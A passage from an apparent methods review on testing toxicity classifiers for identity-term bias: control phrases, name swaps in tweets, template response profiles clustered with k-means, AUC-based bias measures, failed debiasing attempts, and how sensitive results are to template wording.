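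The baseline score cancels out of the controlled shift, so an unusual score caused by the original pronoun doesn't affect the result. In an invented example, "She never answers my emails" scores 0.15, and replacing "She" with "A deaf person" raises the score to 0.30. Three control phrases in the same position give scores of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24, an average of 0.22. The shift is 0.15, but the controlled shift is 0.08. The other 0.07, nearly half of the increase, is the average shift for the control phrases.

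This control also helps where a disability phrase turns a complaint about one person into a general claim. "A left-handed person should not be allowed to drive" is as general as the same sentence about a deaf person, so the control removes whatever the classifier adds to the score for generalising. It does not remove the difference in score between insulting a vulnerable group and insulting left-handed people, and that difference may be legitimate.

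The baseline does not cancel in measures without a sign, such as the mean absolute shift or the number of changed labels. For these, the tester should calculate the measure for each control phrase and check whether the test phrase gives a clearly larger value. The invented names suggested earlier can serve as controls for names. Anyone testing many terms should also correct for the number of terms. With 56 phrases, the simple correction Yang and colleagues used would require a p-value below 0.05 / 56, or about 0.0009.

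Including a clearly offensive phrase, such as an outright insult, helps check the test's sensitivity. If that phrase does not stand out from the controls, the test is too weak to support conclusions about the other terms.

The controls add little computation. Testing ten control phrases in 1,000 sentences requires 10,000 more scores, and the same controls can be reused for every test phrase with the same form.

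### The case for real text

Barriere and Cifuentes (2024), in *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity*, argue for testing classifiers on the kind of text they will process in use, partly because results from templates depend on the templates' wording. They used a program to find people's names in 8,891 random English tweets, then replaced each name with a common one of the same gender from another country. They made 50 versions of each tweet for each country and ran four widely used classifiers on them. The table gives the change in how often a classifier assigned each label, relative to the unaltered tweets.

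| Names from | Negative sentiment | Anger | Hate speech | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +5.4% | +2.7% | +23.5% | +4.8% |
| United States | +5.0% | +4.0% | +22.0% | +6.1% |
| India | +7.9% | +8.7% | +10.0% | −1.6% |
| Poland | +3.4% | −2.4% | +9.5% | −1.3% |
| Morocco | +4.2% | +60.3% | +2.0% | −4.9% |

The increase in anger for Moroccan names is far outside the range for the other 14 countries tested, which runs from −2.5% to +8.7%. Every country's names went into the same tweets, so the subjects of the tweets cannot explain the difference. The test needed no labels, and because it used ordinary tweets, including their slang and misspellings, the result would be hard to dismiss as an artefact of odd test sentences.

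A control is necessary because names from every country listed made negative sentiment more common and positive sentiment less common. Barriere and Cifuentes suspect that swapping in any name makes a tweet slightly unnatural. American names can serve as a rough control. They raised the number of negative labels by 5.0%, so most of the 7.9% increase for Indian names probably has little to do with India.

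Comparison with the unaltered tweets is especially misleading for hate speech. The general effect of swapping a name is unknown, so only the difference between the countries is reliable. If any swap raises the number of hate labels by about 10%, British names add to that increase and Moroccan names reduce it, whereas the comparison suggests simply that British names make a tweet look hateful. The percentages also exaggerate the effect. Hate labels rose by 23.5% while other labels fell by only 0.2%, so the increase amounts to about two tweets in every thousand.

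Part of the difference between countries could come from how familiar the names are. Barriere and Cifuentes measured how unlikely each version of a tweet was according to the underlying language model. Among versions of the same tweet, those with more unlikely names tended to get less positive scores, but the correlation was only about −0.14, so familiarity measured in this way explains very little. The procedure also has weaknesses. In a check of 100 cases, 12% of the "names" the program found were not people's names. The program replaced names without adjusting the rest of the tweet.

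A site's own comments are the best guide to a term's average effect there, but they are much less useful for measuring its effect in hostile sentences, because a random sample contains so few. Barriere and Cifuentes' results imply that the classifier labeled slightly under 1% of the unaltered tweets as hate. At that rate, a tester would need more than 10,000 tweets to get 100 hateful ones, but could write as many hateful sentences from templates as the test requires.

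## Response profiles built from templates

Ghosh and colleagues put each test word into each of their 33 templates and kept every score. A word's response profile is the list of its scores, ordered by the templates' baseline scores. They sorted the profiles by shape, expecting the shape to help separate unfair reactions from justified ones.

The words came from tweets in India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. Earlier researchers had mostly started from ready-made lists of identity terms, which miss words that matter mainly outside the West. For example, Perspective API scored "You are a Tamilian!" at 0.74 but "You are a Californian!" at 0.17. It also missed local abuse such as "presstitutes", an Indian insult for journalists that blends "press" and "prostitutes". A sentence with that word scored 0.18, while the same sentence with "prostitutes in the press" scored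 0.71.

### Finding the words to test

Without a list to start from, Ghosh and colleagues searched about 73 million tweets from 2018 and 2019 for words that were more common in a country's toxic tweets than in either its other tweets or the toxic tweets of the other six countries.

For the first condition they compared the word's log-odds in the two sets of tweets and divided the difference by its standard error:

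z = [log-odds(word in toxic tweets) − log-odds(word in other tweets)] / standard error

Dividing by the standard error stops rare words from filling the list. Suppose a country's toxic tweets contain 100,000 words and its other tweets 900,000. One word appears 60 times in the toxic tweets and 180 times in the rest, while another appears once in the toxic tweets and three times in the rest. Both are three times as frequent in toxic tweets, so the difference in log-odds is 1.10 for each. The standard error is about 0.15 for the common word and 1.15 for the rare one, which gives z-scores of 7.4 and 0.95. Only the common word would pass a usual cutoff of 1.96. The version Ghosh and colleagues used also accounts for how common each word is overall, which pulls extreme log-odds differences for rare words towards zero.

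The second condition removes swear words that people use everywhere. Ghosh and colleagues pooled equal numbers of toxic tweets from the seven countries. A word that occurs 70 times in the pool and isn't tied to any country should occur about ten times in the Indian tweets. If it occurs so much more often that chance would produce a count that high at most 5% of the time, the word counts as Indian.

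Ghosh and colleagues borrowed this test from Chang and McKeown (2019). *Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language* used it to find words that people use more often about women or about men, with a stricter cutoff because it was testing thousands of words. Ghosh and colleagues report no such correction, so their lists probably include some words that passed by chance. This does little harm, because the templates test whether the classifier reacts to each word.

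A more serious limitation is that no person judged which tweets were toxic. Ghosh and colleagues relied on Perspective API's own scores, which made the search easier but means it can miss slurs that the classifier does not recognise. Such a slur can get onto the list only if people often use it alongside abuse that the classifier does recognise, rather than mostly in tweets that otherwise look mild.

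The lists ranged from 260 words for Jamaica to 666 for India, with 3,702 entries in all. They mixed insults with words such as "muslims", "feminists" and "journalism". Ghosh and colleagues kept the nouns and named entities, which made up 77% of the entries, or about 2,850. Scoring each one in 33 templates takes roughly 94,000 classifier calls.

### The templates

Each template contains the word "person" or "people", and its score with that word in place is the baseline. These nine cover the range:

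| Template | Baseline score |
|---|---|
| "The person is there" | 0.050 |
| "I am going to the movies with a person" | 0.116 |
| "These people don't make any sense" | 0.243 |
| "I don't value the opinion of a person" | 0.319 |
| "I really dislike person" | 0.445 |
| "A person disgusts me" | 0.550 |
| "I hate person" | 0.762 |
| "These people are illiterate" | 0.794 |
| "Person sucks" | 0.887 |

Ten of the 33 templates are neutral and score between 0.05 and 0.12. The other 23 are hostile and score between 0.24 and 0.89, with only two above 0.8. None of the 33 is friendly, so a profile cannot show how a word changes the score of praise or thanks.

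The baselines are ordered by the classifier's scores, and a reader might well disagree with that order. "These people are illiterate" scored higher than "I hate person", and much higher than "These people come here and destroy our country" (0.687). "Just looking at a person makes me want to throw up" scored only 0.367. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the service's scores do not correspond to the severity of a text. The left side of a profile therefore holds the sentences to which the classifier gave low scores, which are not always the mildest.

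Some words fit the templates badly. The test was meant for nouns, but the lists include adjectives such as "filthy", as well as plurals such as "morons", which produce sentences like "I hate filthy" and "You are a morons". Five templates contain "people" but not "person", and Ghosh and colleagues do not explain what they replaced in those. Part of a word's profile may therefore reflect how the classifier responds to broken grammar.

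### Reading a response profile

A profile plots each template as a point, with its baseline score on the horizontal axis and its new score on the vertical axis. If the word changes nothing, all the points lie on the diagonal where the two scores are equal. A point above the diagonal is a template whose score the word raised, and its height above the line is the shift. ScoreSens is the mean shift across all templates.

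A horizontal and a vertical line at a site's threshold divide the same graph into four parts. Points in the top left are templates that the classifier labels toxic only once the word is in place. Points in the bottom right are templates that lose the toxic label once the word is in place. In the other two parts, the label stays the same, however much the score changes.

Ghosh and colleagues found four common shapes. The scores below are invented to illustrate them, with five baselines standing in for the 33:

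| Baseline score | Middle rise | High throughout | Low-end rise | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Mean shift | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

On a graph, the middle rise is a curve that bulges above the diagonal and comes back towards it at the top. The curves for words such as "muslim" and "feminist" have this shape.

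A word that scores high throughout appears as an almost level line near the top of the graph. Indian words with this profile include "coward", "hypocrite", "fools" and much stronger insults.

The low-end rise begins like the middle rise but soon returns to the diagonal. A word with this profile raises the toxicity score of a neutral sentence but barely changes the score of an already hostile one. Examples are "presstitute", "selfish", "arrogant" and "thug".

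A flat profile stays close to the diagonal throughout. "Wife", "country" and "journalist" have flat profiles, as one would hope. So does "congi", a slur for supporters of India's Congress Party that the classifier had evidently never learned.

### Sorting the profiles with k-means

Nobody can compare hundreds of graphs by eye and be consistent about it, so Ghosh and colleagues had a standard algorithm, k-means clustering, sort them into groups. The algorithm treats each profile as a point with 33 coordinates, one for each template. The squared distance between two words is the sum of the squared differences between their scores:

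distance²(x, z) = Σ (x_i − z_i)², summed over the 33 templates

The user picks the number of groups, k, and the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Choose k starting profiles as the centres of the groups.
2. Assign every word to the group with the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average profile of the words assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no word changes group.

Only differences between words affect the groups. Each template has a single baseline, so subtracting it from every word's score leaves the distances between words unchanged, and grouping the words by their shifts would give the same result as grouping them by their scores. A quirk in how Perspective API handles the word "person" would therefore distort the graph but not the groups.

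The ten neutral templates have a disproportionate effect on the distance between words, because words' scores differ most in them. They would account for about 60% of the squared distance between a word with no effect and one that scored 0.95 in every template.

K-means assigns every word to one group, even when the word lies almost halfway between two. Suppose a new word scores 0.17, 0.44, 0.60, 0.77 and 0.92 on the five baselines above. Its squared distance is 0.033 from the middle rise and 0.023 from the low-end rise, so it joins the low-end rise group. A list of the words in each group would not show how close the decision was.

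The algorithm cannot choose k, the number of groups. With the best possible grouping, a larger k never increases the total squared distance between words and their centres, and the total reaches zero once every word has its own group. Ghosh and colleagues tried values from three to six and chose four after looking at the results, because fewer groups merged words that behaved differently and more groups left some with very few words.

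That is a reasonable way to choose, but it does not show that words come in four kinds. K-means with k = 4 returns four groups from any data with at least four different profiles, even if the profiles vary continuously. The result can also depend on the starting profiles. Chang and McKeown, who clustered words by meaning, ran the algorithm 50 times and kept the best result, while Ghosh and colleagues do not report repeat runs. Ghosh and colleagues also clustered each country's words separately, so the groups do not match exactly across countries. The flat group varies most because it depends on how many of a country's insults the classifier has learned.

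### From a shape to a judgement

The sorting was meant to place each word on two axes. One is the paper's distinction between causal and correlational associations, and the other is whether a higher score for the word is desirable. "Desirable" describes the classifier's reaction, not the word, so a higher score is desirable for a slur.

| | A higher score is desirable | A higher score is undesirable |
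|---|---|---|
| The classifier reacts to the word (causal) | "coward": correct | "muslim": harmless text scores too high |
| The classifier does not react (correlational) | "congi": abuse goes unnoticed | "country": correct |

*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, describes a word that wrongly raises the score as a "spurious correlation", although it belongs in the causal row here. Both descriptions make sense because the word was only correlated with abuse in the training data, but the classifier learned that link, so the word itself now raises the score.

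Substitution identifies the row fairly directly, but the column depends on the word's meaning and how people use it, and the classifier's scores contain no information about either.

In the flat group, "wife" and "congi" have much the same profile, and only somebody who knows Indian politics can tell that "congi" is abusive. The group is still useful to a developer as a shortlist. Its words appeared unusually often in tweets that the classifier scored as toxic, but the classifier does not react to the words themselves, so the group should include slurs that the classifier fails to recognize.

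Ghosh and colleagues interpret the low-end rise as a sign that the classifier has learned that the word is offensive, but too weakly. That fits "presstitute", but the same group also contains "terrorist", "killer" and "murderer", for which this shape may be right. "You are a murderer" is a grave accusation and should score well above "You are a person". "A murderer disgusts me" is an unremarkable thing to say, and there is no reason for it to score above "A person disgusts me".

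The middle rise, which Ghosh and colleagues took as a sign of bias, is the most doubtful case. All the templates in the middle of the scale are hostile to whoever they mention, so inserting "muslim" turns them into attacks on a religious group, and a higher score is easiest to defend there. A constant effect in log-odds would also produce a rise in the middle. The middle-rise column in the table just adds 1.2 to the log-odds of each baseline.

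The ten neutral templates provide better evidence of unfairness. "This is a muslim" should score about the same as "This is a person", and since neither sentence is an attack, a difference can't be justified by treating attacks on groups as more toxic. Ghosh and colleagues describe the low-end and middle rises as similar at the start, so words like "muslim" seem to raise the scores of neutral sentences too, but they give no figures for the neutral templates alone. The gap between the scores for "You are a Tamilian!" and "You are a Californian!" suggests how large the effect can be.

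It would also help to have a template whose hostility is aimed at something else, such as "A person told me the film was garbage". If "muslim" raised the score of that sentence, the classifier would be reacting to the word and not to an attack on Muslims.

A rise at the low end is harder to attribute to the scale. In the table, the word adds about 1.2 to the log-odds of the mildest sentence and nothing to those of the most hostile one. No single number per word could describe both effects, so for words of this kind a profile contains information that a mean omits.

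### Asking people who know the words

To check the groups against human judgement, Ghosh and colleagues recruited 25 raters per country, though none for Jamaica. Each rater judged 60 words, including ten controls with known answers, and marked each word as inoffensive, sometimes offensive, highly offensive or unknown to them. This gave five ratings for each of 250 words per country. The researchers discarded everyone who got more than three controls wrong and converted the remaining answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

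They predicted that words with a middle rise would be no more offensive than flat ones, since the classifier's response to them was an error. They expected words with a low-end rise to be more offensive than either, perhaps as offensive as the known insults.

The ratings mostly agreed. In every country with raters, low-end words were on average more offensive than flat words and less offensive than words that scored high throughout. In India, the middle-rise and flat words did not differ significantly, as Ghosh and colleagues would expect if the classifier's reaction to "muslim" and "feminist" was a mistake.

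The groups could still differ, even though the comparison found no significant difference. If the 250 Indian words were evenly divided among the four groups, and the average ratings of words within a group had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about 0.05. The comparison could then easily miss a real difference of 0.1. Ghosh and colleagues also warn that their Indian raters probably over-represented the middle class, the upper castes and a few states with large technology industries, so they may not be the best judges of words that offend people outside those groups.

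Nigeria was the exception, as its raters found the middle-rise words more offensive than the flat ones, and even slightly more offensive than the low-end ones. Ghosh and colleagues thought these words, including "feminist", "africans", "junkie" and "maggot", were only slightly negative. They concluded that people inside a community can judge words differently from people outside it.

A simpler possibility is that the raters were right about "junkie" and "maggot", which are insults in most places. If an identity term and a moderate insult both add a moderate amount to the log-odds, they will have the same shape, and k-means will group them together. The Nigerian result would then be expected, because the shape does not distinguish harmless words from mildly offensive ones. The average ratings of "africans" and "maggot" would largely settle the question, but Ghosh and colleagues report averages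 for groups, not for individual words.

The ratings also help in judging whether profiles improve on the mean shift. Middle-rise words must have larger mean shifts than low-end words, because the two groups start alike and only the low-end words return to the diagonal. But the Indian raters found the low-end words more offensive, so using the mean shift to rank the two groups by offensiveness would put them in the wrong order.

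That is a point against one use of the mean, but it does not show that the shape was needed. In the invented table, the four shapes have mean shifts of 0.47, 0.19, 0.06 and 0. A tester could divide a list of mean shifts into four bands, get much the same groups, and find the same pattern of ratings. A better test would compare words with equal mean shifts but different shapes. If raters judged those words differently, the shape would provide information that the mean does not. Ghosh and colleagues do not report such a comparison, so their claim that the shape gives clues to desirability remains plausible but largely untested.

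The search found biases that nobody had specified beforehand. The Indian words with a middle rise included names of religions ("muslim", "hindu", "christian"), nationalities ("pakistani", "australian") and political positions ("communist", "liberals"). A tester who began with a list of religions would have missed the nationalities and political positions.

### Measuring bias in real comments

Ghosh and colleagues then tried to remove the biases. They could not retrain Perspective API, so they trained their own classifier from DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on a large body of general text. They used the comments that Jigsaw released for its 2019 contest as training data. When they repeated the word search with this classifier's scores, they found 150 words, all of which they had also found with Perspective API's scores. They studied the 120 that appeared in at least ten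 toxic and ten non-toxic comments.

The bias measurements use real comments instead of templates, and apply five measures devised by Borkan and colleagues. Three of these build on the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means the classifier puts every such pair in the right order, while guessing would give 0.5. Calculating the AUC doesn't require a threshold. Each measure separates the comments that contain a given word (the subgroup) from those that do not (the background).

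The other two measures, the average equality gaps, compare toxic comments with toxic ones and harmless comments with harmless ones:

average equality gap = 1/2 − P(background comment scores higher than subgroup comment)

The gap runs from −0.5 to 0.5. It is zero if comments with the word are equally likely to score higher or lower, and positive if they tend to score higher.

A small invented example illustrates all five. Among comments with the word, two harmless ones score 0.3 and 0.6, and two toxic ones score 0.7 and 0.9. Among comments without it, two harmless ones score 0.1 and 0.2, and two toxic ones score 0.5 and 0.8.

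| Measure | What it compares | Value in the example | What a bad value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Toxic and harmless comments, both with the word | 1.0 | The classifier cannot tell them apart when the word is present |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Toxic comments without the word, harmless ones with it | 0.75 | Harmless comments with the word score too high |
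| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Harmless comments without the word, toxic ones with it | 1.0 | Toxic comments with the word score too low |
| Positive average equality gap | Toxic comments with and without the word | 0.25 | The word goes with higher or lower scores for toxic text |
| Negative average equality gap | Harmless comments with and without the word | 0.5 | The word goes with higher or lower scores for harmless text |

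In one pair in four, a harmless comment with the word scores 0.6 and a toxic comment without it scores 0.5, so the BPSN AUC is 0.75. On a set of templates, the first public version of Perspective API's toxicity model had a BPSN AUC of only 0.43 for "homosexual", so a harmless sentence with that word outscored a toxic sentence without it more than half the time. The subgroup AUC was 0.98, so the model still separated toxic from harmless sentences when both contained the word.

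The equality gaps pick up smaller shifts than the AUCs do. Borkan and colleagues simulated a classifier that gave one group slightly higher scores, though not high enough to mix up harmless and toxic comments. All three AUCs stayed at 0.99 or above, but both gaps rose to 0.42.

They also simulated a case that none of the five measures detects. A group's scores were centred on the same values as the background's but spread more widely, and the scores for toxic and harmless comments still did not overlap. The AUCs were all 1.0 and the gaps were almost zero. A word that raised some scores and lowered others by similar amounts could produce this pattern, and these measures would miss it for the same reason ScoreSens does.

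### Three attempts to remove the bias

Ghosh and colleagues changed the training in three ways:

- **Deletion:** they removed every training comment that contained any of the 120 words.
- **Substitution:** they kept the comments but replaced each of the words with a marker for an unknown word.
- **Rebalancing:** they took the finished classifier and trained it further on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments for each word.

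The bias measures below are averages over the 120 words. F1 is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | F1 | Overall AUC | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive gap | Negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Deletion | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Substitution | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
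| Rebalancing | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

None of the three changed the bias much. The negative gap of 0.25 means that a harmless comment with one of the words outscored a harmless comment without it about 75% of the time. Afterwards, the figure was still between 74% and 76%.

Deletion and substitution did, however, lower the classifier's F1 from 0.70 to 0.60 and 0.63, respectively. Overall AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02, so the classifier still ranked comments about as well as before, but their scores had moved relative to the threshold. A different threshold might recover some of the lost F1. Ghosh and colleagues also say these two treatments increased bias on four of the five measures. The increases are tiny, though, and because overall AUC also fell, they may reflect a slightly worse classifier more than a more biased one.

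Because the bias persisted in a classifier whose toxicity training data contained none of the words, Ghosh and colleagues concluded that DistilBERT had probably acquired it during its earlier training on general text. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), however, examined two tasks, including the classification of toxic Wikipedia comments, and attributed most of the variation in bias to the data used for the final training.

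The two findings are compatible. Removing every comment that contains "muslim" leaves comments about mosques and Islam in the toxicity data. A model whose earlier training linked these words to "muslim" can learn from the remaining comments to associate the subject with abuse, then extend that association to "muslim" when the word appears later.

Rebalancing also failed in later work. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) report in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that simply changing how often words occur together in the final training data is ineffective once a model has been pre-trained.

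Ghosh and colleagues report only comment-based measures for the retrained classifiers, which makes the results harder to interpret. Real comments that contain "muslim" could score higher because of their subject or tone, even if a retrained classifier ignored the word completely. Testing the retrained classifiers on the 33 templates would have separated the effect of the word from the effect of the rest of the comment. The treatments may therefore have weakened the reaction to the words themselves more than the table suggests.

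The averages also mix words that need different treatment, so Ghosh and colleagues broke the results down by the four shapes. Rebalancing improved the measures most for the known insults, which the classifier already handled correctly, and moderately for words with a low-end rise. It barely improved them for "muslim" and the other middle-rise words. Deletion and substitution significantly worsened the equality gaps for the flat words, which needed no correction unless they were slurs.

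To repair this classifier, a developer would have to lower its reaction to "muslim" and raise its reaction to "presstitute", but each of the three treatments applies the same change to both words.

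## How results change with template wording and model version

Each point in a response profile comes from one sentence, which the tester could have worded differently. For example, "I hate person" could have been "I loathe person" or "I cannot stand person". A fixed set of templates gives stable results only if the classifier scores such wordings similarly. Several research groups have tested this assumption on other measures of bias, and it has often failed.

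### Rewriting five toxicity templates

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took five templates from the collection that Dixon and colleagues started and rewrote them in 43 ways. They changed tenses ("NAME is a ADJECTIVE IDENTITY" became "NAME was a ADJECTIVE IDENTITY"), swapped in synonyms, or added a few words or an exclamation mark. A small group of language-technology experts voted on which rewrites to keep. For the classifier, Seshadri and colleagues took RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and trained it further on 95,000 Wikipedia comments.

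They used Dixon and colleagues' measure, the summed gaps between each term's false positive rate (FPR_i) and the overall rate (FPR):

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR_i|, summed over the identity terms i

FNED is the same sum for false negative rates. Over all five templates, the rewrites lowered FPED from 7.69 to 5.78 and raised FNED from 1.22 to 2.77. The table gives the mean for each template's rewrites, with the standard deviation in brackets.

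| Template | Rewrites | Test sentences | FPED, original | FPED, rewrites | FNED, original | FNED, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAME is a ADJECTIVE IDENTITY | 10 | 72,000 | 7.52 | 5.65 (1.98) | 1.21 | 2.80 (1.31) |
| Being IDENTITY is ADJECTIVE | 8 | 1,600 | 3.71 | 1.66 (1.32) | 1.91 | 3.42 (1.96) |
| You are a ADJECTIVE IDENTITY | 6 | 1,600 | 19.2 | 14.9 (3.65) | 0.24 | 0.56 (0.81) |
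| VERB IDENTITY | 7 | 400 | 10.2 | 10.7 (2.54) | 5.60 | 2.19 (2.70) |
| I am / I hate IDENTITY | 12 | 100 | 1.96 | 1.93 (1.57) | 1.96 | 6.41 (8.84) |

The top row supplies 95% of the sentences, so it mostly determines the overall figures. If all five templates counted equally, FPED would fall from 8.5 to 7.0, and FNED would rise by 41%, from 2.2 to 3.1, instead of by 127%.

The standard deviations matter more than the averages. Every original value lies within 1.6 standard deviations of the mean for its rewrites, so the original wordings were not unusual, and any other single wording would have been about as unreliable. The spread in the bottom row is very large because each term has only a handful of the 100 sentences. No term can add more than 1 to the sum, so an FPED of 19.2 requires at least 20 terms.

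Some of the change may be due to length rather than bias. Most of the rewrites are longer than the originals, and toxic Wikipedia comments tend to be short, so the classifier may have given the rewrites lower scores whatever group they named. At a fixed threshold, lower scores would reduce false positives and increase false negatives, and the differences between terms in each rate would tend to move in the same direction as the rate. Error rates can also jump when a score moves only slightly across the threshold, so the scores in a response profile could be steadier than these error rates.

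### The same problem in other tests

In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) altered two published tests of whether models link occupations with gender. In one of them, WinoGender, a model must identify whom "he" refers to in sentences such as one where an engineer tells a client that "he would need to make all future payments on time". The bias score is the share of sentences in which the answer changes when "he" becomes "she". They replaced words with synonyms, such as "future" with "upcoming", or added adjectives and clauses that had no bearing on the answer. SpanBERT scored as less biased than the small version of UnifiedQA on the original sentences, but as more biased when the client was described as someone "who just returned from the beach". The same edit could raise one model's score and lower another's, so no standard correction would work.

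In the other test, BiasNLI, a model judges whether "The doctor bought a bagel" implies or contradicts "The man bought a bagel". The correct answer is neither, and the score is the percentage of such pairs that the model labels neutral. Negating both sentences lowered one model's score from 41.64 to 13.40 and swapped its rank with a RoBERTa model's. Selvam and colleagues call this a large reduction in bias, although a lower score on their scale means more bias. They also repeated the test 100 times, each time with a random tenth of the occupations, and the results for three of the models overlapped so much that their order depended on which occupations were drawn.

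Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022) argue in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models* for replacing templates with real sentences. They turned Wikipedia's descriptions of 893 occupations into openings such as "A tailor is a person who makes, repairs, or alters clothing professionally, where", and compared how likely GPT-2 was to continue them with "he" or "she". For the small version of GPT-2, the average gap between the two probabilities was 0.060 with these openings and 0.164 with 17 short templates such as "The tailor said that".

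The gap varied widely between templates. It was 0.006 after "wanted that", 0.040 after "desired that" and 0.266 after "drove because". Much of this variation is an effect of scale, like the one that complicates toxicity shifts. GPT-2 seldom continues "wanted that" with any pronoun, so the probabilities of "he" and "she" are both small, and the difference between them must be small too. On average, the gap was 2.6 times as large for templates ending in "because" as for those ending in "that", but "he" was about 2.5 times as likely as "she" after "because" and 2.3 times as likely after "that".

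Alnegheimish and colleagues also replaced the occupation with "person". In the templates, 56% to 77% of the gap remained, depending on the version of GPT-2, so most of it had nothing to do with occupations. Natural sentences did no better. For the two larger versions, their gap with "person" was at least as big as with the occupation. Alnegheimish and colleagues still take the template result as a reason to prefer natural sentences, though they caution against calling either kind of test more accurate. Subtracting a baseline, as perturbation sensitivity analysis does, deals with this problem more directly than changing the sentences.

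### Do newer models have the same weakness?

RoBERTa, GPT-2 and the other models in these three studies are now old. More recent studies have not repeated the toxicity experiment with identity terms. They suggest that wording still affects the results, but not always enough to change the conclusion.

The work closest to toxicity classification is *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025). Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models, which check chatbot output for harmful content. They had a small language model respond to prompts from ToxiGen and paraphrase its own responses, then counted how often at least one paraphrase changed the label. This happened for less than 1% of the responses that the guard models had scored as clearly safe, but for between 36% and 75% of those scored as clearly unsafe. The contrast is large, although round figures such as 50% and 75% suggest that few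 responses were in the unsafe group. Some paraphrases may have been milder than the originals, because the model that wrote them also judged whether they kept the meaning.

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes. Across five equivalent wordings of the question, the answer changed at least once in 17.1% of cases. Some of that variation was random, because answers changed in 6.3% of cases even when the identical question was asked three times, compared with 10.5% for three different wordings. A model's overall score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points with the wording, but the ranking of the models was mostly stable.

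Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), a new template reversed the direction of the measured stereotyping in two of five models that score chatbot answers during training. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which examines language models' internal representations, paraphrasing roughly halved the measured differences between groups but left them easy to detect. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), models rated the intelligence of people in 500 places. One model, Jev-1.14, gave lower ratings where infant mortality was higher, and the correlation stayed between −0.72 and −0.76 under five versions of the request. With GPT-6 Luna, the main change was in refusals, which rose from 10% to 61% when the rating scale was reversed.

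### Separating the score level from the wording

In a response profile with one template per level, every change of level is also a change of wording:

shift in template i = effect of level i + effect of wording i

The change in a template's score when a term is inserted can depend on both the template's baseline score and its wording, and a single measurement can't separate the two. Among Ghosh and colleagues' 33 templates, "I hate person" has a baseline of 0.762 and "These people are illiterate" has a baseline of 0.794. If a term raised the first score by 0.15 and the second by 0.02, the profile would drop sharply, and the tester could not tell whether the baseline level or the wording was responsible.

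Wang and Song found that Hy4 Preview recognised "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hateful but missed the same sentence about women. The model's explanation was that the sentence about women expressed dislike of a specific individual. A profile for "women" that relied on this template would dip at the template's level because of the words "like you".

Comparing templates with similar scores helps a little. The ten neutral templates are in effect ten wordings of one toxicity level, but only two templates score above 0.8. If toxicity classifiers behave like the guard models that Pinneri and Louizos tested, wording matters least for the neutral templates, which are where the set has the most wordings.

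The remedy is to write several paraphrases for each level. The next table shows invented shifts for one term, with four wordings at each of three levels.

| Baseline level | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| About 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
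| About 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Using only the first wording at each level would show a steep rise in the middle, while using only the fourth would show an almost flat profile. The means rise by 0.07 in the middle, but the standard error of that difference is 0.05, so four wordings are too few to establish the shape. About nine wordings per level would bring the difference to twice its standard error.

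The graph should show the mean as a curve with a band around it, and each paraphrase as a point. A band of one standard deviation shows how far a single new sentence might fall from the curve, which matters to a site that scores comments one at a time. A band based on the standard error shows how precisely the tester has estimated the mean, and is the right one for comparing two terms.

Building the sets takes some care:

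1. Choose several different meanings for each level, such as hatred, disgust and an insult to intelligence. Paraphrases of "I hate person" alone would show how the classifier treats hatred, not how it treats sentences at that level.
2. Write several wordings of each meaning, and have people check that the meaning survives and that every term fits grammatically.
3. Score each wording with a neutral word. Paraphrases will not all have the same baseline, and discarding those that fall outside the level would favour sentences with accidentally high or low scores. It is safer to keep them all and plot each at its own baseline, using a second neutral word to calculate the shift.
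4. Redraw the paraphrases at random, with replacement, a thousand times within each meaning, and recalculate the profile each time. If the tester sorts words into groups, this also shows how often a word changes group.

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes a similar resampling of templates and a simpler check that leaves out one template at a time. The main results held in both.

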